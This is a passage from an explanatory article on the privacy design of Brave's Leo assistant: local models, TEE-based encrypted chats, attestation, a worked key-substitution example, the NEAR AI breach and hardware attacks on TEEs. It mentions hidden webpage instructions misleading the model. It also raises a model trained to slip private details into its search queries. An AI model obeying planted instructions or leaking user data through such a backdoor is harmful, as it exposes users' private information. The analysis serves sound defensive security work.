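Speed depends on the hardware. Clayton reports in *Brave New World* that Llama 3 8B can produce up to 149 tokens a second on an Nvidia RTX graphics card, or about 110 words, which is much faster than anyone reads. Nvidia measured this itself, using inputs of only 100 tokens. A long webpage can run to thousands of tokens, and the model has to process them all before it starts to answer.

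The Brave researchers found that a 3-billion-parameter model running on a phone could answer roughly 490 to 590 prompts before the battery ran out. Heat was a more immediate problem, as an iPhone 14 Pro reached 47.9°C after one full conversation. Some devices ran out of memory or restarted. These were 2024 phones and models, and newer ones should do better. The researchers also tried passing the work to a small computer elsewhere in the home, which generated text 1.78 times as fast as a phone and could run for longer. With BYOM, a weak laptop can also pass its work to another computer in the home.

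Setting up BYOM involves typing commands into a terminal, though Brave says it takes "no special technical knowledge". Balaskas also switches on two experimental browser settings that Brave's instructions don't mention. One of them lets Leo contact private addresses. He adds that the model's server must be running before the browser opens, or Leo will report a connection error.

Some of Leo's features have been slow to reach BYOM users. In mid-2025 Brave said that tab organization would work with their models "soon". Version 1.89, released in spring 2026, added support for these models to tab focus, which gathers the tabs on a given topic.

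Running a model locally also does not stop instructions hidden in a webpage or document from misleading it, as Brave's *Indirect Prompt Injection remains a fundamental security challenge for AI* reported in June 2026.

### Built-in local models

Most of the setup would disappear if Brave shipped a local model inside the browser. In the June 2025 roadmap, McAlister listed "integrated, pre-configured client-side models" as both unfinished work and a future plan. He wrote, without giving a date, that Brave was "exploring" fully integrated local models, which could work offline and suit tasks with higher security needs.

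Brave has apparently not delivered them. TechRadar's *Brave Leo AI review* (mid-2026) describes BYOM as the way to keep everything on the device, and Brave's release notes from late October to early December 2026 mention no built-in language model. They do mention on-device, English-only speech recognition, which Brave began rolling out to a quarter of users in November. Brave also published a 4-bit copy of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model in April. The model would fit on most laptops, but compression also saves money on servers, so its release is weak evidence of what Brave plans to put in the browser.

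## Encrypted chats and proof of what the server runs

On 20 November 2025, Eich and Ali Shahin Shamsabadi, a senior privacy researcher at Brave, published *Verifiable Privacy and Transparency*, a post about the main weakness of Leo's hosted models. Users have to take Brave's word for what happens on the server, and Eich and Shamsabadi proposed moving from this "trust me bro" process to "trust but verify". The proposal was Brave's first concrete step toward the cryptographic guarantees Eich had named as a goal in 2024.

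Eich and Shamsabadi want users to be able to verify that Brave keeps its privacy promises about Leo, and that Leo's answers come from the model they chose or paid for. The second check matters because a company that hosts models could save money by secretly substituting a smaller one, and many users would never notice.

The post cites *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a 2025 study that tested ways to detect whether a provider has secretly substituted a different model. The researchers simulated this by using compressed copies of a model, sending some requests to a cheaper one, or using the genuine model only for known test questions. Methods that relied on the text of the answers often failed, especially against compressed copies. Comparing the probabilities the model gave to each word worked better, but many providers don't reveal those. The study shows that substitution would be hard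 to detect, but it doesn't show that companies do it. Leo had a mild case of substitution with Snowflake's version of Llama.

### How a server can prove what it is running

Normally, whoever administers a server can read its memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor, sealed by hardware, that is meant to keep even the server's operator from reading its contents. Leo's encrypted chats use Intel processors that seal off a whole virtual machine and Nvidia graphics processors that run the model in a similar protected mode. The hardware also encrypts the data passing between the two.

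To show outsiders that the trusted execution environment (TEE) is really isolated, the hardware produces an attestation, a signed report on the code running inside. The hardware hashes the software as it loads, so changing a single line gives a different hash. The software creates a pair of encryption keys, keeps the private key inside the TEE and has the hardware include a fingerprint of the public key in the report. The processor then signs the report with a key that its manufacturer has certified. Anyone checking the report needs to confirm the signature, compare the code's hash with that of the published source code, and make sure the fingerprint matches the public key they were given.

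Biderman, Narayan and Ré described a similar design for private chats in *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025), six months before Brave's post. Their protocol also marks each message with a single-use number, which stops an attacker from resending a recorded message.

Brave cited a benchmark of Nvidia's Hopper processors, which found that this encryption slowed most typical queries by less than 7% and had almost no effect on speed with larger models and longer texts. Most of the delay came from moving data in and out of the graphics processor, so it matters less for large models, which spend relatively more of their time calculating. Staff at Phala, which sells TEE hosting, worked on the benchmark, but Biderman and colleagues also called the delay negligible for a model of about 32 billion parameters.

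### The first version

Brave began with one model, DeepSeek V3.1, on TEEs run by the hosting company NEAR AI, and offered it only in Nightly. When a user selected the model, Brave checked the attestation report and showed a green label if it was valid. Brave wrote that such reports could give "absolute assurance", but users had to trust Brave that it had seen a valid one. In its post, Brave promised protection from the company hosting the model but made no comparable promise about itself.

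A reply in the Brave forum thread *Erratic Behavior of Leo AI*, apparently from Brave's staff, blurred this point. It said that with most Leo models users had to "trust brave", but with DeepSeek on NEAR AI "you can verify it yourself". At that stage users could not run the check in their browsers, though Brave said it planned to move it there.

### What happens to an encrypted chat

On 15 October 2026, Brave released encrypted chats in the ordinary browser as well as its test versions. Its announcement, partly copied in *Brave Browser AI Leo Gets End-to-end Encrypted Chat*, opens with someone asking an AI about a worrying lab result late at night. It cites a 2026 poll by KFF, a health research organization, in which a third of US adults said they had used chatbots for health information. Of those, 41% had uploaded personal medical information.

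The feature is still in beta and covers only GLM 5.3 Flash, from the Chinese developer Z.ai. A blood test sent to another hosted model gets the older protections. With GLM, the request goes through these steps, as Antipov (2026), in *Никакой магии, чистый хардварный параноический кайф*, describes them:

1. The browser obtains a public key tied to the TEE, after Brave's servers have checked the attestation.
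2. It encrypts the question, the page context and the earlier conversation using Oblivious HTTP (OHTTP), a protocol in which one server sees the sender's address and another sees the content, but neither sees both.
3. Brave's AI Gateway receives the encrypted request, removes the IP address and forwards the rest to NEAR AI.
4. Software inside the TEE decrypts the request and passes it to the model.
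5. The same software encrypts the answer, which travels back through the gateway to the browser.

| Party | User's IP address | Text of the chat |
|---|---|---|
| Brave's gateway | Yes | No |
| NEAR AI's staff | No | No |
| Software inside the TEE | No | Yes |
| Brave Search, if the model uses it | No | Only the search queries |

The table assumes that everyone follows the design. Even then, the gateway can see when someone uses Leo and roughly how much text passes in each direction.

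The encryption follows a standard called Hybrid Public Key Encryption (HPKE), which combines three algorithms. The first, X25519, lets the browser and the TEE agree on a shared secret even though the gateway sees everything they send each other. In a small example using the arithmetic modulo 23 from the payment tokens, if the TEE's private exponent is 3, its public key is 2^3 = 8. The browser picks a temporary exponent, 4, and sends 2^4 = 16. It then computes 8^4 = 4,096, which has a remainder of 2 when divided by 23. The TEE computes 16^3, which is also 4,096, and gets the same remainder. The gateway saw the 8 and the 16, but it can't get the 2 without one of the exponents. X25519 does the equivalent with points on a curve and far larger numbers.

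HKDF-SHA256 then derives an encryption key from the shared secret. AES-128-GCM uses that key to encrypt the text and adds a short code that lets the recipient detect changes made to the message in transit.

The browser makes a new temporary key pair for every request, but the TEE's key presumably lasts longer. Someone who recorded the traffic and later stole the TEE's private key could decrypt the old messages. The less often NEAR AI replaces that key, the more messages they could read.

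### Searching the web from inside the TEE

GLM can still search the web by sending queries directly from the TEE to Brave's Search API, which returns relevant passages from webpages. The queries come from the server's address instead of the user's, and Brave says the search does not reveal the original conversation.

But a search engine has to read a query to answer it. If the user asks whether their iron level is dangerous, the model might search for the causes of that exact reading, and Brave would receive the query without knowing who sent it. Such queries usually reveal little, though the model could also include a name from the page. Brave has advertised "true Zero Data Retention" for the Search API since January 2026. That may well be true, but users have to trust Brave to keep its promise, and the encryption was meant to make that trust unnecessary.

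### Whether Brave could read the chats anyway

In its summary of the October announcement, Brave says of encrypted chats that "even Brave can't read them, and you can verify it". The first claim is true of the gateway as Brave describes it, but the second was premature, because Antipov reports that Brave's servers check the attestation and the browser does not. In the announcement, Brave says the TEE must present an attestation "that's verified" before any prompt leaves the browser, but doesn't say in that sentence who verifies it.

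This matters because a dishonest gateway could give the browser a false key. In the small example, the gateway picks its own private exponent, 5, and sends the browser 9, the remainder from 2^5, instead of the TEE's 8. The browser computes 9^4 = 6,561, which leaves a remainder of 6, and sends its 16 as before. The gateway computes 16^5 = 1,048,576 and gets the same remainder, so it can decrypt the blood test, keep a copy, encrypt it again with the TEE's real key and send it on. The user gets a normal answer from the right model, and Brave has both the text and the IP address.

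There is no sign that Brave has done this. Doing so would require a deliberate attack on its own users, rather than just a decision to stop deleting their chats. A court order to preserve logs, like the one OpenAI received, would leave Brave with encrypted text it could not read. To get readable chats, a court would have to order Brave to change how the gateway works, a much more drastic demand. So the encryption is an improvement even before Brave finishes the checks.

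Moving the check into the browser would defeat the simple version of the attack. The gateway would have to hand over the signed report, which contains the fingerprint of 8, and the browser would reject the 9. The gateway couldn't edit the report without breaking the signature. It could start a genuine TEE of its own running software that copies the chats, but that software's hash would not match any version the browser accepts. The browser would also have to reject outdated versions with known holes, or an attacker could run one of those.

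Brave also plans to publish a log of the TEEs' keys. If the browser accepts only logged keys, an operator can't give one person a special key without publishing it, where outsiders may notice. This works only if everyone sees the same log. Comparing keys by hand is less reliable, since two users might have different keys because they reached different servers. A log could also help with a possible similar weakness in Leo's payment tokens.

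*How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes a flaw in Venice, a rival service that also sells access to models in TEEs. The key for encrypting the answer travels outside the encrypted part of the request, so Venice's own server could replace the key and read the reply. Four volunteer reviews, including Miller's, had missed this. Standard OHTTP derives the answer's key from the same secret as the question's, which should protect Leo from this attack.

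### Which model is answering

At release, the attestation covered the hardware and the software around the model, Antipov explains, but did not prove which weights (trained parameters) that software had loaded. NEAR AI could in principle load a cheaper model into the approved software and still pass the check, so the second demand in Eich and Shamsabadi's post remained unmet. Brave nevertheless says in the opening of its announcement that the attestation confirms "the integrity of the model".

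Brave plans to add the weights, including proof that optimized versions correspond to the original GLM 5.3 Flash. This proof is necessary because hosts often compress models, and a compressed file has a different hash from the original even if the host compressed it honestly. The name of NEAR AI's configuration file for this model, which Miller links to, suggests that NEAR AI stores the weights in 4 bits.

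A substituted model mainly threatens the quality of the answers, because the weights can't send text anywhere by themselves. Web search may be an exception, since someone could train a model to slip private details into its queries.

### The break-in at NEAR AI

About three weeks after the release, an attacker broke into one of the TEEs. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) acknowledges that on 8 November the attacker could have seen requests, including confidential ones, as one server processed them. The weakness was in SGLang, the open-source program that runs the model inside the TEE. According to Miller, SGLang's function for updating a model's weights can run incoming data as code. NEAR AI had not set the administrator password meant to protect this function. It relied on its proxy to block outside requests, but a bug in the proxy let one through.

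The attacker also downloaded account details for about 100 users of a discontinued chat product and took data, including chat histories, from 18 AI agents that ran outside the TEEs. NEAR AI says it has fixed the SGLang flaw on all its servers, replaced its credentials and found no sign that anyone accessed the chat product's stored conversations.

It is unclear whether the breach affected Leo's users. *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reported that, as of 10 November, NEAR AI had not said whether the server handled any Leo chats. The configuration file that Miller cites for the missing password is for GLM 5.3 Flash, the model Leo uses. This makes it more likely that Leo chats were exposed, but NEAR AI also serves the model to other customers.

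Checking the attestation in the browser would not have stopped this attack, because the server was running the approved code and that code was vulnerable. Publishing the code helped a little. The company teemoon, which makes an Android app for NEAR AI, had been reviewing NEAR AI's software since July. In August it noted that the control functions needed no password, but it missed the two flaws that made this exploitable. So far, few people are doing the checking that Brave's slogan calls for. Miller knows of only one professional audit in this area, a 2025 review of a component called dstack, and of no provider whose bug bounty covers such systems.

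### Attacks on the hardware itself

TEEs are also vulnerable to physical attacks, which software updates can't easily fix. In 2025, several groups of university researchers showed that someone with physical access to a server could break the protection by placing a small device between the processor and its memory and using the data that passed through it. One of these attacks, TEE.fail, needed less than $1,000 of equipment and worked on the Intel technology that Leo's TEEs use. The researchers extracted keys for signing attestations. An attacker with such a key can produce a valid-looking attestation for a machine without TEE protection, and a browser that checked it would accept it.

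Intel and AMD replied that their TEEs are not designed to resist physical attacks of this kind, and Nvidia pointed to physical security as a way to reduce the risk. These replies are reasonable if the concern is a remote hacker, but less reassuring if it is the company that owns the building, since a TEE is supposed to keep that company out too. Someone who can't accept this risk can still use a local model.

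Brave uses the phrase "end-to-end encryption" for Leo, but one end is a server in somebody else's data center, whereas in a messaging app the two ends are the phones of the people talking. *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs* (Portnoy and Klosowski, 2026) objects to treating trusted execution environments (TEEs) as a solution for AI in messaging apps. The objection is weaker for Leo when users choose to send their own lab results to a model, and stronger when the open page is an email from someone who didn't choose to share it with one.

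### Apple and Google

Apple announced a comparable system, Private Cloud Compute, in June 2024, well before Brave's post. It runs on servers with Apple's own chips. The user's device checks the server's attestation itself and sends data only to servers whose software appears in a public log. Apple's system started with both of these protections, which Brave still had to add. An outside company runs Apple's relay, which hides the user's IP address, while Brave runs Leo's gateway itself.

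Google introduced Private AI Compute in November 2025, the same month as Leo's first TEE model. It runs on Google's own AI chips and uses outside relays to hide users' IP addresses. The security firm NCC Group reviewed the system and found that timing differences in a relay might help identify users under some conditions, which Google considered a low risk. Leo had no comparable published audit covering the whole path a chat takes when it launched encrypted chats.

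Leo's design spreads trust among Brave, NEAR AI, Intel and Nvidia, and runs a model that anyone can download, whereas Apple designs the device, the server and the chip itself. Leo's approach makes it harder for one company to cheat alone once the browser does its own checking, but it also gives an attacker more companies to break into. The larger AI companies are moving in the same direction. Miller reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had both published papers on private inference before OpenAI said in November 2026 that it was testing it.
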